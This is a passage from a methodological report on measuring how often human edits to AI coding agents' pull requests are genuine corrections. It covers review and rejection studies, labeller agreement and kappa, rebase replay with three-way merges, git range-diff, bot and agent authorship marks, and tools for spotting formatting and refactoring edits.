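The definition narrows from row to row, and the mix of agents also changes. In Peralta and colleagues' sample, reviewers added commits to 16 of 49 pull requests from Copilot but to only 1 of 167 from Codex. Almost half of the sample came from Codex, which lowered the average. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that Codex writes better code, because projects differ in how strictly they check submissions, and a developer who repairs the code before opening the pull request leaves no reviewer's commit. Baumann and colleagues' session logs suggest that a lot of editing happens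 at that stage.

According to Peralta and colleagues, the reviewers' feedback and commits commonly concerned missing tests, the configuration of automated checks and the project's own conventions, rather than the code's core function, but they give no count. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises a similar finding by Khelifi and colleagues, who compared agents' and people's pull requests. Most interventions on agents' pull requests were guidance, which included enforcing project conventions and explaining project-specific context. By the three-step test, an edit that rests on context the agent couldn't have read isn't a correction.

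Studies of review comments also seem to conflict, though their results can both be true. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* describes an analysis that sorted inline comments on agents' pull requests into twelve themes and found functional correctness to be the most frequent. Cynthia and colleagues found that functional issues made up 24.9% of core developers' comments and 18.3% of peripheral developers', while evolvability issues made up 52.8% and 59.3%. Evolvability covers naming, documentation, organisation and several other matters, so it can outnumber functional issues as a group even if none of its parts does alone.

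### Rejected pull requests

Developers of agents may be wrong to treat a rejected pull request as an example of bad code, just as they may be wrong to treat an edited line as a corrected one. Peralta and colleagues examined 353 rejected pull requests and recorded an agent failure only where they could see evidence of one, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. They found such evidence for 126 (35.7%). Another 110 (31.2%) were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work or becoming inactive. For the remaining 117 (33.1%), no reason was visible.

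Agreement between annotators was high, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.90. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) But they were agreeing about what the record showed, and for a third of the cases it showed no reason for the rejection. Agent failures made up 53.4% of the cases with a visible reason. Their true share of all cases could be anywhere from 35.7%, if none of the unexplained cases were failures, to 68.8%, if all of them were. Peralta and colleagues are right that rejections overstate agents' errors, but their figures don't establish that failures are a minority.

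Other studies also left many rejections unexplained. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, could find no clear reason for 151 of 306 rejected bug fixes (49.3%). They classed 17 as functionally incorrect or incomplete and 21 as failing automated checks. In 23 cases the agent itself had failed, for example because its session ended unexpectedly. Watanabe and colleagues found no explanation for 59 of their 92 rejections.

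*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) assigns only 2% of 600 rejected pull requests to a category called "agentic", which covers problems such as licensing and ignoring a reviewer's instructions. The 2% excludes other agent failures such as failed builds and tests, which have their own category, with 17%. As with edits, comparing percentages from two studies means little without first comparing their categories.

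### Maintainers' verdicts on patches that pass tests

METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, removed some of these uncertainties by asking maintainers for their reasons. Its experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues in which a patch counts as a solution if it passes automated tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 of the issues, and said whether they would accept each one or request changes. The main analysis covers the patches that passed the tests. After adjusting for how strict the maintainers were with human patches, METR found that they would not have accepted roughly half of these AI patches.

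The design rules out adaptations to later changes in the main branch because METR placed each patch on a copy of the project in its historical state. METR also didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch, and it asked them to overlook missing tests.

The maintainers had to give one main reason for each refusal: the patch didn't resolve the issue or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. The first two reasons often point to error corrections, even though the patches had passed the tests. "Code quality" is harder to interpret because it includes both breaches of the project's standards and code that a maintainer finds too long-winded.

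The most useful result for attribution may be that the same maintainers accepted only about 68% of the 47 human-written patches they reviewed, all of which the projects had already merged. So they wanted changes to about 15 patches that an earlier maintainer had accepted. They still rated the human patches as about 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, and METR infers that the last stage involves some subjectivity. Standards may also have changed since the original merges, and the maintainers worked without their usual automated checks.

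If maintainers disagree about finished human patches that often, some of the changes they request from agents must also be matters of preference, which another competent maintainer might not require. One can't simply subtract the 32% from the refusals of AI patches, because those patches may have had different faults. The maintainers only gave verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show how many lines they would have changed.

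### Edits to single pieces of code

*How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) studies changes at a smaller scale than the pull request. The researchers collected 53,614 before-and-after pairs from 1,141 developers who had accepted code completions, which are pieces of code that an AI suggests as a person types. An extension to the code editor saved the file whenever the developer paused, so the data include intermediate edits that never reach a commit.

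A language model classed 56% of the saved states as changing what the code does, 14% as improving its quality, 10% as customising it (new text in a message, for example, or another variable name) and 9% as removing it. The 56% isn't a rate of corrections either, because developers who accept a completion are usually still writing the program, and the category includes adding new methods as well as repairing wrong logic. It also leaves out repairs to syntax errors, which are nearly always corrections but count as improving quality.

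Rahman and colleagues followed 854,139 individual lines after they were merged, but inferred the reason for each change from the whole commit that made it. If a commit was tangled, meaning it mixed changes made for different reasons, every line in it was assigned the same purpose.

### Which base rates are usable?

In Watanabe and colleagues' table, 214 merged Claude Code pull requests from early 2025 had been revised, and the labellers found no bug fix among the revisions in 112 of them. By these labels, anyone who assumed that a revised patch must have contained a bug would have been wrong about half the time.

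Some edits under *fix* will be adaptations or scope changes, and excluding them would lower the 47.7% figure. Some under *docs*, *style*, *test* or *build* will be corrections because they repair breaches of a written rule, and including those would raise it. The study measures neither amount, so 47.7% is not even an upper or lower limit on the share of revised pull requests that contain a correction.

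A share of lines can't be calculated from this table. Herbold and colleagues estimated such shares, but for commits they had selected because each one fixed a bug. Applying their percentages to human diffs in general would assume that every diff contains a correction.

The rates will also change as agents do. The newest model in METR's experiment is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many patches went from failing the tests to passing them with only quality problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then mostly improved quality. If later models continue this trend, corrections of behaviour will become a smaller share of human edits, and a base rate from 2025 will overstate how common they are.

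A team that needs a base rate for its own project therefore has to measure it. Suppose it draws 200 edits at random from its human diffs, applies the three-step test, and finds that 60 are corrections. The estimate is 30%, with a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points. The margin is wider if many of the edits come from the same few pull requests, because one reviewer's habits can then account for many of them. If the team can't determine the cause of another 40 edits, the share of corrections in the sample is between 30% and 50%, and drawing more edits won't narrow that range.

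## How far do people agree on which lines fix a bug?

A base rate that a team measures by hand is only as reliable as its labels, so it matters how often two people would label a line the same way. The most detailed evidence comes from Herbold and colleagues, whose tangling estimates appeared earlier. They collected four independent labels for every changed line in 3,498 bug-fixing commits, enough to tell careless labels from real disagreement.

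### Four labels for every line

The commits fixed 2,328 bugs in 28 Java projects of the Apache Software Foundation and changed 289,904 lines. Researchers had already checked by hand that the bug reports described real bugs and that the commits belonged to those reports. Without that check, many of the reports might not have described bugs. Herzig (2013) examined more than 7,000 issue reports and code changes for a doctoral thesis and found that 34% of the reports were misclassified.

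The 64 labellers, most of them researchers, chose a project and received random bugs from it. For each changed line they had to pick one of six labels:

- contributes to the bug fix
- changes only whitespace
- documentation
- refactoring
- test
- unrelated improvement that the fix didn't require

Labellers couldn't skip a bug or answer "don't know". A line had a consensus label if at least three of its four labellers agreed. The software suggested labels for lines that were likely to be documentation, whitespace or refactoring changes, but labellers were instructed not to trust these suggestions. They did overrule some of them. Of the 23,682 lines that an automatic detector had marked as refactoring, 21.6% got "bug fix" as their consensus label.

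| Label | All changed lines | Production code |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 25.1% | 49.2% |
| Test | 39.6% | 0.0% |
| Documentation | 14.0% | 21.7% |
| Whitespace | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| Refactoring | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Unrelated improvement | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| No consensus, at least one vote for bug fix | 8.9% | 14.3% |
| No consensus, no vote for bug fix | 6.0% | 3.1% |

Production code here means the Java files of the program itself, without tests and examples.

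The two estimates, 17% to 32% of all changes and 66% to 87% of changes to production code, are consistent because the second excludes the tests and documentation that usually accompany a fix. Suppose a commit changes four lines of production code, three of them to repair the bug, and adds eight lines of tests. The repair is then 25% of all changed lines and 75% of the changed production code, the same as the medians that Herbold and colleagues found. The 49.2% in the table is lower than 75% because it weights every line equally rather than every commit, so large commits with a small share of bug-fixing lines lower it.

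Another mismatch, between the
abstract and introduction on one side and the results section on the other, is harder to explain. The results section gives 22% to 38% for all changes and 69% to 93% for production code (60% to 93% in one sentence). The abstract also says that about 11% of lines are hard to label, where the table has 8.9%, and the introduction puts careless labels at 7.9%, where the results have 7.5%. The journal version by Herbold and colleagues has the same discrepancies. A software error forced the labellers to recheck about a tenth of the lines, so the abstract and introduction may date from an earlier stage of the analysis. The figures in the results section are safer, because most of them follow from the published tables. None of the differences changes the overall picture.

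### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of lines that two people label alike. Suppose two labellers go through 100 edited lines and decide for each whether it is a correction:

| | Second labeller: correction | Second labeller: something else |
|---|---|---|
| **First labeller: correction** | 12 | 8 |
| **First labeller: something else** | 8 | 72 |

They agree on 12 + 72 = 84 lines, or 84%. But each of them calls 80 of the 100 lines "something else", so they would often agree even if they handed out their labels at random. The expected agreement by chance is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the labellers actually achieved:

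κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50

If each labeller had called half of the lines corrections and they had still agreed on 84, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.68. The same percentage agreement can therefore give quite different kappas, and it is least informative when one label is rare, as corrections may well be. In the original example, at least one labeller called 28 lines corrections, but both did so for only 12 of them. For training a model on corrections, this low overlap matters more than the 84% agreement.

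Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labellers, and Fleiss' kappa handles more. Herbold and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.67, which is "substantial" by a common convention. Given how often each label occurred, this means that two randomly chosen labellers agreed on roughly three lines in four. This figure probably overstates their agreement a little, because it covers all lines, and about two fifths of those were tests, which a labeller could mark a whole file at a time with one click. Herbold and colleagues give no kappa for production code alone.

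### Slips and disputes

Herbold and colleagues estimated how often labellers make mistakes by counting a vote as a mistake when the other three labellers of that line all agreed on a different label. By this measure, 7.5% of all votes were mistakes, as were 9.0% of votes on production code.

Slips alone can't account for the lines without consensus. If each of four people slips with probability 0.09, the chance that exactly two of them do is 6 × 0.09² × 0.91², or about 4%. In production code, 14.3% of the lines lacked consensus and had at least one vote for bug fix. Most of these must be lines about which people had different opinions. (Some of the lone dissenters will also have had an opinion rather than a lapse of attention. The true slip rate is then lower and the gap wider.)

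The labellers seem to have known that some lines were hard to label. Of the 35 who answered a survey, 55% said they had been unsure about 11% to 20% of their lines. The disputes were concentrated in a minority of commits, as 71.3% had full consensus.

Even slips matter when a team has only one labeller. If 20% of the edits are corrections and the labeller has a 9% chance of mislabelling any edit, the labeller will mark about 25% of the edits as corrections, and more than a quarter of those won't be. If three people label each edit and the majority decides, the share of false corrections drops to about 9%, as long as the slips are independent. A majority vote doesn't help where the labellers share a misunderstanding of the code.

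### Fix or improvement?

Herbold and colleagues list every combination of votes on the disputed production lines. Summing the combinations shows that 54% of these lines had at least one vote for "bug fix" and one for "unrelated improvement", while 39% had votes for both "bug fix" and "refactoring". Few disputes involved tests.

Individual errors also lean towards "bug fix". A labeller had an 18.5% probability of choosing "bug fix" when the consensus was "unrelated improvement", but only a 4.2% probability of making the opposite error. One plausible reason is that everybody knew the commit fixed a bug, so "bug fix" was the natural answer for a line they didn't fully understand.

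Sometimes people understand the code completely and the answer still isn't clear. Herbold and colleagues call one such case the "new block problem". A program crashes because it calls `a.foo()` when `a` is empty, and the developer puts the call inside a check:

```diff
-a.foo();
+if (a != null) {
+    a.foo();
+}
```

The line with the call has only moved to the right. One can label it as whitespace, since not a single visible character in it is different, or as part of the fix, since the call now runs only under a condition. The developer could also have written the fix so that the call never appears in the diff:

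```diff
+if (a == null) return;
 a.foo();
```

Most labellers counted every changed line in such cases as part of the fix. That is reasonable for the repair as a whole, but it makes the number of "bug-fixing lines" depend on how the developer wrote the same repair.

Some commits contained no repair, although they were correctly linked to real bugs. One only added tests, because an earlier fix for another bug had already removed the fault as a side effect. Another only updated the change log, and the fix was in the commit before it.

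The label set causes some disagreement. In *Agentic Repository Mining*, Härtel (2026) had language models label 212 of the same lines, then inspected 34 cases in which at least two of the automated approaches contradicted the human label. In 18 cases, the definitions allowed more than one answer. The evidence favoured a different label in 7 cases and the original label in 6, and the other 3 were impossible to decide. Unlike Zeng and colleagues' commit types, the definitions have no rule that purpose takes precedence over the thing changed, so a restructured test fits two labels, as does a test that checks the repair. The counts from these 34 cases can't be turned into an error rate for the whole data set, because Härtel inspected only contested lines and the original labellers had never agreed on some of the 7.

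### How much noise is left?

Herbold and colleagues estimate that between 3% and 47% of the data is noisy if nobody untangles it by hand. The range covers several uses of the data, each under an optimistic and a pessimistic assumption about the disputed lines, so it isn't a margin of error around one quantity.

Training or testing a program that repairs bugs automatically is the use closest to training a coding agent. Changes to tests and documentation are harmless here because a simple filter removes them, but any refactoring or unrelated improvement in the production code is noise, which affects 12% to 35% of the bugs. The range is lower, 9% to 23%, for finding the file that contains a bug, because one repaired line is enough to make the file a correct answer. The 47% figure is for defect prediction, which learns from past fixes where faults are likely and also has to trace each fix back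 to the commit that introduced the bug. The 3% is the optimistic figure for defect prediction without that tracing.

Earlier estimates of how common tangling is differ for similar reasons. According to Herbold and colleagues' review, Nguyen and colleagues found that 297 of 1,296 bug-fixing commits (23%) were tangled. Kochhar and colleagues counted file changes instead, and found that 140 of 498 (28%) didn't contribute to the fix. Mills and colleagues classed 50% of 2,311 file changes as tangled, but they included all purely added code, even where the addition was the repair, so the true figure in their data could be as low as 32%. Using similar criteria, Herbold and colleagues found 39% to 48% in their own data, which supports Mills and colleagues' estimate over Kochhar and colleagues'.

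Herzig and Zeller's figure of 15% deserves more caution. Herbold and colleagues cite it as a minimum, but Herzig writes in the thesis that "up to 15%" of issue fixes combine several tasks. Herbold and colleagues report that Herzig and Zeller couldn't decide about 2,498 of 3,047 bug-fixing commits and judged 298 of the others to be tangled. The tangled share could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 92%, depending on how many of the undecided commits were tangled.

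### From bug fixes to edits on agents' patches

Changes to tests, documentation and whitespace are mostly easy to recognise, but people disagree about whether a change to the program's behaviour repaired a fault or improved something that wasn't broken. This is probably the most useful result for human diffs, because that distinction is close to the one between a correction and a scope change. Labellers of human diffs will probably have the same trouble.

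The percentages don't carry over to human changes to AI-written patches, because not all of those changes contain a correction. Herbold and colleagues' labellers had a report describing each bug and only had to find the lines that repaired it. The study also covered human-written code from mature Java projects, and labellers needed programming experience but no knowledge of the project. Project members might agree more often, and so might outsiders if they could discuss their disagreements, which these labellers couldn't.

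The study also has no suitable label for an adaptation or a scope change, so it can't show how well people tell the two apart. In the web shop, edit A is a bug fix, but the renamed module (B) and the cap on `size` (C) would both have to go under "unrelated improvement" or another label that fits poorly.

Lines with two purposes may also be more of a problem in edits to agent patches. Herbold and colleagues told labellers to mark such a line as a bug fix if any part of it was one, and the labellers reported that this rarely came up. It could come up more often when a reviewer reworks a short agent patch, because all the edits fall on the same few lines, as with B and D in the web shop.

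### Asking the person who made the edit

Labellers have to infer why someone else changed a line. Asking that person would seem better, and a few studies have used developers' own accounts.

*Identifying Reasons for Software Changes Using Historic Databases* (2000) describes a program that uses written descriptions of changes to sort them into new features, fault corrections and restructuring, and developer surveys that check the results. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (2021) is about SZZ, an algorithm that traces a fix back to the commit that introduced the bug. Its reference data include only fixes whose developers named the commit at fault. The answers are therefore trustworthy but cover a selected group of bugs, and developers who document their fixes this carefully may not be typical.

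*Untangling Fine-Grained Code Changes* (Dias, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2015) came closest to providing the data needed to classify human diffs. Over four months, two developers split their own changes into separate tasks while they still remembered what they had been doing. But two people are a small sample, and knowing that two edits belong to different tasks doesn't establish that either is a correction.

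Developers' descriptions can also be wrong. Härtel found a commit that earlier researchers had labelled corrective because its message described a fix to a `list.size == 0` check. The code change only replaced the check with the equivalent `list.isEmpty()` and altered some logging.

Even an honest and careful editor can report the purpose of an edit more reliably than whether the agent was at fault. The maintainer of the web shop knows why the cap on `size` is there, but may not remember that the issue never mentioned one. It therefore makes sense for the editor to note what prompted each edit when making it, and for someone else to compare that reason with the issue, the prompt and the base. For edit A, the second person would know what to look for from a note as short as "page 1 skips the first orders".

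## Which lines come from a rebase, a bot or the agent itself?

Some of the changed lines in a pull request come from other developers' work on the main branch, automatic tools, or the agent's own later commits. These are worth removing before looking for the reasons behind the edits, because it makes no sense to ask a reviewer about a line they never touched. In the web shop, this removes 12 of the 17 changed lines.

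### Replaying the agent patch on the new base

Four states of the project matter here:

- B0 is the old base, from which the agent started.
- P is the old base with the agent patch applied.
- B1 is the new base, onto which the reviewer rebased the branch.
- F is the merged version.

In the web shop, those 12 lines show up in a direct comparison of P with F because F builds on B1, which already contains the renamed module.

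The remedy is to work out what the project would look like if somebody had moved the agent patch to B1 and changed nothing else:

1. Find B0 and B1. Each is the latest commit that the agent's branch shared with the main branch, B0 at submission and B1 just before the merge.
2. Merge P and B1, treating B0 as their common ancestor. Call the result R.
3. Compare R with F.

The second step is a three-way merge, in which Git compares each stretch of text across all three versions. If only one of P and B1 differs from B0, Git takes the text that differs. If both differ from B0 but match each other, Git takes their common text. If both differ from B0 and from each other, a person has to decide.

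| Place | B0 | P | B1 | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each of the 12 lines in other files | `db` | `db` | `store` | `store` |
| the agent's line that fetches the orders | no such line | `db` | no such line | `db` |

R and F both have `store` on the 12 lines, so those lines don't appear in the comparison. The five remaining lines contain edits A to E. Edit B remains because R has the agent's original line, with the old module name.

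If the main branch changes again between the last rebase and the merge, F should be the last state of the agent's branch. Taking F from the main branch would bring other people's work back into the comparison.

### How far off is the direct comparison?

In *Rebasing in Code Review Considered Harmful*, Paixao and Maia studied merged code reviews with at least two revisions from 11 open-source systems. The paper's table lists 32,798 such reviews (the total in the text, 28,808, leaves out one system). They counted a rebase whenever the parent commit changed from one revision to the next. On average across the systems, 75% of the reviews had at least one rebase. During a review, a median of five outside commits entered the project, changing a median of 13 files and 385 lines.

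Agents' pull requests may be less affected by rebases because they are often merged quickly. In Watanabe and colleagues' study, half of the agents' merged pull requests took no more than 1.23 hours to merge. In Paixao and Maia's data, the median time between the base of the first revision and the base of the last rebase was six days.

Paixao and Maia remove outside work slightly differently, by comparing each revision with its own parent and then comparing the two results. To see how much this matters, they ran a refactoring detector on six Java systems. Comparing the first and last revisions directly gave 117,908 refactorings in total, while their method gave 7,050. On average, the direct comparison reported refactorings from outside the review in about a third of reviews.

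Even the smaller total may be too high for counting human edits. In one review of egit, a Git tool for the Eclipse editor, the direct comparison found 16 refactorings, 14 of which came from outside commits. Paixao and Maia credit the other two to the review because they were in both the first and last revisions. But nobody added those two after the first submission, so a diff of human changes should include none of the 16.

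### When the replay runs into a conflict

In the web shop the replay is clean, meaning that Git can combine the two versions without help. But `list_orders` then crashes on every call, because R calls `db` and B1 no longer has a module of that name. Programmers call a clean merge that breaks the program a semantic conflict, and edit B resolves this one.

In a textual conflict, both sides have changed the same lines, and Git stops until someone resolves the conflict. Suppose `list_orders` had already existed, with the line `rows = db.fetch_orders(0, 20)`. The agent replaces the two numbers with `start, size`, and the other developer replaces `db` with `store`. Somebody then has to write the combined line, `rows = store.fetch_orders(start, size)`.

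The replay can't produce a finished line to compare with the person's, but we can check where each part of the person's line came from. The module name comes from B1 and the arguments from P, so the person only combined existing parts, and the edit is an adaptation. If the line contained `start + 1`, the extra 1 would be in neither version and would need a separate explanation.

Adaptations can be large. In the egit review, the author had changed parts of a big class, `CheckoutDialog`, when outside commits moved much of its code into another class, so the author had to find the moved code and redo the change there. If an agent had written the earlier revision, the diff would show a person replacing most of the agent's work for a reason unrelated to its quality.

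It isn't clear how often this happens. Paixao and Maia say that a rebase "tampers" with a review if outside commits changed at least one of the files under review, which happened in about a third of the reviews with a rebase. This measure can be too high, although they call it a safe underestimate, because two changes to the same file often merge without trouble. It can also be too low, since in the web shop the rename breaks the agent's function without touching its file.

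### Was the line right when the agent wrote it?

An edit that resolves a semantic conflict looks just like a correction, since the agent's line fails and the person's line works. Running `list_orders(1, 20)` on both P and R shows that edit B isn't a correction. The call returns a list of orders on P but crashes on R, and the history between B0 and B1 contains the commit that renamed the module.

This check matters even more when nothing crashes. Suppose the agent had written the correct offset, `(page - 1) * size`, and the other developer had changed `fetch_orders` to count positions from 1 instead of 0. After the rebase, page 2 would begin with the last order of page 1, and the reviewer would add 1 to the offset. Anyone who saw only the agent's line and the merged line would think the agent had made an off-by-one error, but the agent's line gives the right page when run on B0.

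### Comparing two versions of a series of commits

An agent's branch may contain several commits, which a reviewer can reorder, combine or drop. The command `git range-diff B0..P B1..F` compares two versions of such a series: the commits that lead from B0 to P and those that lead from B1 to F. It compares patches with patches, so the result excludes most changes that other people made on the main branch.

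The command first matches up corresponding commits. According to Git's manual, it diffs the two commits' diffs for every possible pair and scores the pair by the number of lines in the result. A commit left without a partner also gets a score, by default 60% of the size of its own diff. Git then picks the pairing with the lowest total score.

Suppose the agent's commit has a diff of 40 lines, the reviewed version also has 40, and the diff between the two has 8. Pairing them costs 8, while leaving them unpaired costs 24 + 24 = 48, so Git pairs them. If the reviewer had rewritten enough to make the diff between them 50 lines, Git would show one commit as removed and an unrelated one as added. A reader could then easily mistake the agent's surviving lines for the reviewer's work. Raising the 60% (with `--creation-factor`) helps Git pair heavily rewritten commits, but also makes it more likely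 to pair unrelated ones.

Short patches are most at risk because a few edits change a large part of them. In the web shop, three of the agent's four lines differ in the merged version.

`range-diff` also matches each commit with at most one other, so if a reviewer squashes two of the agent's commits into one, at least one of them will look deleted even though all its lines are still there. The command ignores merge commits too, so if a reviewer merges the main branch into the agent's branch instead of rebasing, and replaces `db` with `store` as part of that merge, `range-diff` won't show edit B.

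Git's manual also warns that `range-diff` output is meant for people, not programs, and may change between versions. The replay is better for processing many pull requests, and `range-diff` is useful for inspecting single cases.

### When the history is gone

All these comparisons need P, and the project's history may no longer contain it. After a squash merge, P remains only in the pull request's list of commits. Rebasing also hides that a merge took place. In *Understanding Merge Conflicts and Resolutions in Git Rebases*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out that earlier studies found merges by looking for commits with more than one parent, and so missed rebased branches.

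Force pushes do more damage because they replace the branch on the server with a rewritten version, and Cynthia and colleagues note that edits hidden this way leave no observable record. If the web shop's reviewer amends the agent's commit to include all five edits and force-pushes the result, the pull request appears to contain only one commit. That commit still carries the agent's name, because Git keeps the original author when somebody amends a commit. A researcher would conclude that the project had accepted the patch unchanged, and would credit the agent with the cap on `size`.

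If the reviewer first force-pushes only the rebase and edits later, the agent is wrongly blamed for a mistake. The agent's commit now sits on B1, so B1 looks like the base the agent worked on. Because B1 has no `db` module, the agent seems to have used a module that didn't exist, and edit B seems to correct this. A rebase normally preserves the author date, which may be the only remaining hint that the agent's line is older than the rename.

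A team can avoid both errors by storing a copy of P and the identifier of B0 when the agent submits. Rewriting commits needn't destroy the evidence if the review system keeps the old versions. Paixao and Maia's data come from Gerrit, a review system where developers amend their previous revision every time, yet the data set has a complete copy of the project for every revision and for its parent.

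### Formatters and dependency bots

Some commits come from bots rather than from a person or the agent. A dependency bot, for example, updates the versions of the libraries a project uses. If its commit is on the main branch, it is part of B1, and the replay removes it along with every other change from that branch.

When a bot commits to the agent's own branch, it has to be recognised by its name. Cynthia and colleagues did this for review comments, excluding accounts whose names end in "bot" and accounts on a list of known bots. For commits, they describe a simpler rule that counts everything without an agent's mark as a developer's work. Under that rule, a commit from a reformatting bot would count as a human modification.

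Formatters on a developer's own computer are harder to spot, because their changes are committed under the developer's name. One could well have made Edit E. Many editors can reformat a whole file on saving, and the reviewer may never have noticed the new quotation marks in the neighbouring function.

To find such edits, one can run the project's formatter on R, with the version and settings in use at the time, and compare the result with F. If the formatter uses double quotation marks, E disappears and four changed lines remain. This shows only that a formatter could have made the edit. The comparison also removes layout changes that a written project rule required of the agent, and those are corrections. It is therefore better to set the removed lines aside than to delete them, and to check which ones the agent wrote.

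### Which commits did the agent write?

Agents often continue to work on a pull request after submitting it, as Claude did in about two fifths of the revised pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues examined. To separate the agents' commits from the developers', Cynthia and colleagues looked for marks that the agents leave:

- Copilot and Cursor appear as the author of the commit, under the names `copilot-swe-agent[bot]` and `Cursor Agent`.
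- Claude Code adds a "Co-authored-by" line to the commit message, while the developer remains the main author.
- Codex commits have a "Codex" label before them in the pull request's record.

Watanabe and colleagues found their pull requests by searching descriptions for the phrase "Generated with Claude Code" and used the co-author line to attribute the revisions. They call such text markers "brittle". A developer can rework Claude's code by hand and commit it with Claude's mark, which hides the human edit. A developer can also commit Claude's code without the tool, which makes the agent's revision of its own work look like a human edit. Neither study measured how often its rule was wrong, and there is no evidence that the two errors cancel out.

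Even a correct mark applies to the whole commit. If the reviewer fixes the page offset by hand and then asks Claude to add the cap on `size`, a single commit with a co-author line covers both changes.

Even when the agent's later commits are known, comparing only its first version (R) with the final version (F) can hide human work. Suppose R has the right page offset, the agent's second commit breaks it, and a reviewer repairs it. The line is then the same in R and F, so the comparison misses the repair. Comparing each human commit with the state just before it avoids this. It also shows who deleted a line, which `git blame` can't do because it only shows which commit last changed each line still in the file.

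The second mistake is to ignore everything the agent changed. If a reviewer comments that page 1 skips the first orders and the agent then fixes the offset, the fix isn't part of the human diff because no person changed the code, but the first submission was still wrong. Anyone who counts the agent's errors should list such fixes separately, with the comments that prompted them.

### Recording authorship while the code is written

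A tool that records authorship as code is written doesn't have to infer it from commit messages. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft specification for such records. Each record labels a range of lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and can link the range to the conversation that produced it. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), a short assessment the consultancy published in April, reported early interest from teams that wanted to trace changes better.

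Each record's line numbers apply to one revision. To look up a line in the current code, a program uses `git blame` to find the commit that last changed it, then opens the record for that commit and searches for the range that contains the line. A range can also carry a hash, a short code computed from its text, so that a program can recognise the lines after they have moved. The hash stops matching as soon as somebody edits any of those lines, so it can't help trace the lines that a human diff changes.

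In the web shop, the line that fetches the orders would count as "mixed". That label is accurate, but it doesn't show which words the reviewer changed, so you still need the earlier version. Cursor's specification also lets each tool decide what happens to the records after a rebase or merge.

Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, saves a checkpoint before and after each edit by an agent. It counts whatever has changed since the agent's last edit as human, and whatever the agent's edit adds as AI. When the developer commits, the tool attaches the result to the commit as a note. A rebase creates new commits without notes, so the tool reconstructs the notes.

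The reconstruction serves a different purpose from attribution, though. According to Git AI, if somebody tweaks a line while resolving a conflict, the tool still matches it to the original AI author, "so nothing is lost". That is sensible for measuring how much AI-written code survives, but in a human diff it would hide adaptations like edit B and any correction the person made while resolving the same conflict.

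Git AI's current documentation lists renaming a file with `git mv` as another known gap in its records. An older description by Git AI adds that formatters can cause AI-written lines to be recorded as human, and that squash and rebase merges made through a hosting site's web page don't update the notes. Some of this may have improved since. Neither account gives an error rate. The tool also has to be running while the agent works, so it has no records for pull requests that predate its use.

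The link to the conversation may be the most useful part of such a record for finding causes, because it can lead to the prompt. The prompt could show whether anybody had told the agent about the limit of 100 orders before it wrote the function.

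## Which edits leave the program's behaviour unchanged?

The web shop's human diff has five edits, not counting other people's lines and the agent's later commits. Two of them, the new variable name (D) and the quotation marks (E), don't change the program's behaviour. Tools can find many such edits by comparing R (the agent patch replayed on the new base) with F (the merged version), without anyone having to guess the reviewer's reasons.

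### Formatting

The method that takes the least work is to run the same formatter over both versions and compare the results. This can also catch edits made by a developer's own formatter, such as E. The formatter needn't be the project's here, because the aim is only to give both versions the same layout.

Telling the diff program to ignore spaces takes even less effort, but it's unsafe in Python, where indentation decides which lines belong to a loop. If a reviewer moves `return total` four spaces to the right, the function may return after the first item instead of the last. A formatter leaves that line where it is, so the change still shows in the diff.

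Formatting can also make a diff longer. If a new variable name pushes a line over the maximum length, the formatter breaks the line into several, and all of them show up as changed.

### Syntax trees

Comparing syntax trees avoids this problem. A syntax tree represents code by its grammatical parts instead of its lines. The agent's line that fetches the orders looks roughly like this, with the reviewer's changes on the right:

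```
assignment
    name: rows                  -> orders   (D)
    call
        function: fetch_orders
            name: db            -> store    (B)
        argument: start
        argument: size
```

B and D share a line but are separate nodes in the tree. E disappears here too, because Python's parser stores the same string whichever quotation marks surround it.

GumTree, a widely used program for comparing syntax trees, first pairs the largest identical subtrees in the two versions. It then pairs the nodes above them if enough of their contents already match. An unpaired node is an insertion or a deletion, a pair with different names is an update, and a pair in different places is a move. If a reviewer moves a function further down the file, GumTree therefore reports one move, while a line diff shows a block of deleted lines and a block of added ones.

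The tree comparison still treats both B and D as one name replaced by another. But only this function uses the name `rows`, while `db` refers to a module that no longer exists. To tell the two edits apart, a tool has to determine what each name refers to.

### Refactoring detectors

*Extracting Concise Bug-Fixing Patches from Human-Written Patches in Version Control Systems* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes how refactoring detectors work. A detector matches the classes, methods and variables of two versions, identifies which ones are new or gone, and applies rules to the result. For example, if a method in one class matches a method in another, and the two classes don't match each other, the developer has moved the method.

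For edit D, the steps are roughly these:

1. `list_orders` in R matches `list_orders` in F, since the name and the parameters are the same.
2. Inside the function, the two lines that fetch the orders match, as do the two `return` lines.
3. `rows` exists only in R and `orders` only in F. They get their values in matching lines, and wherever R uses `rows`, F uses `orders`.
4. A rule for this pattern reports a renamed variable.

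D covers two lines, but the detector reports it once. B doesn't fit the rule because the function never creates `db`, and the cap on `size` has no matching line in R.

RefactoringMiner is the best-known refactoring detector. *RefFilter* (2025) gives RefactoringMiner's average precision (the share of reported refactorings that are real) as 99.6% and its recall (the share of real refactorings that it reports) as 94%, for 40 types of refactoring in Java. Version 3.1.2, which *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) used, detects 103 types and also handles Python, but the Java figures may not hold for Python. *ActRef* (2025) presents a detector built for Python with a recall of 91%. This detector is less precise than older tools when somebody has split a function or merged one into its caller.

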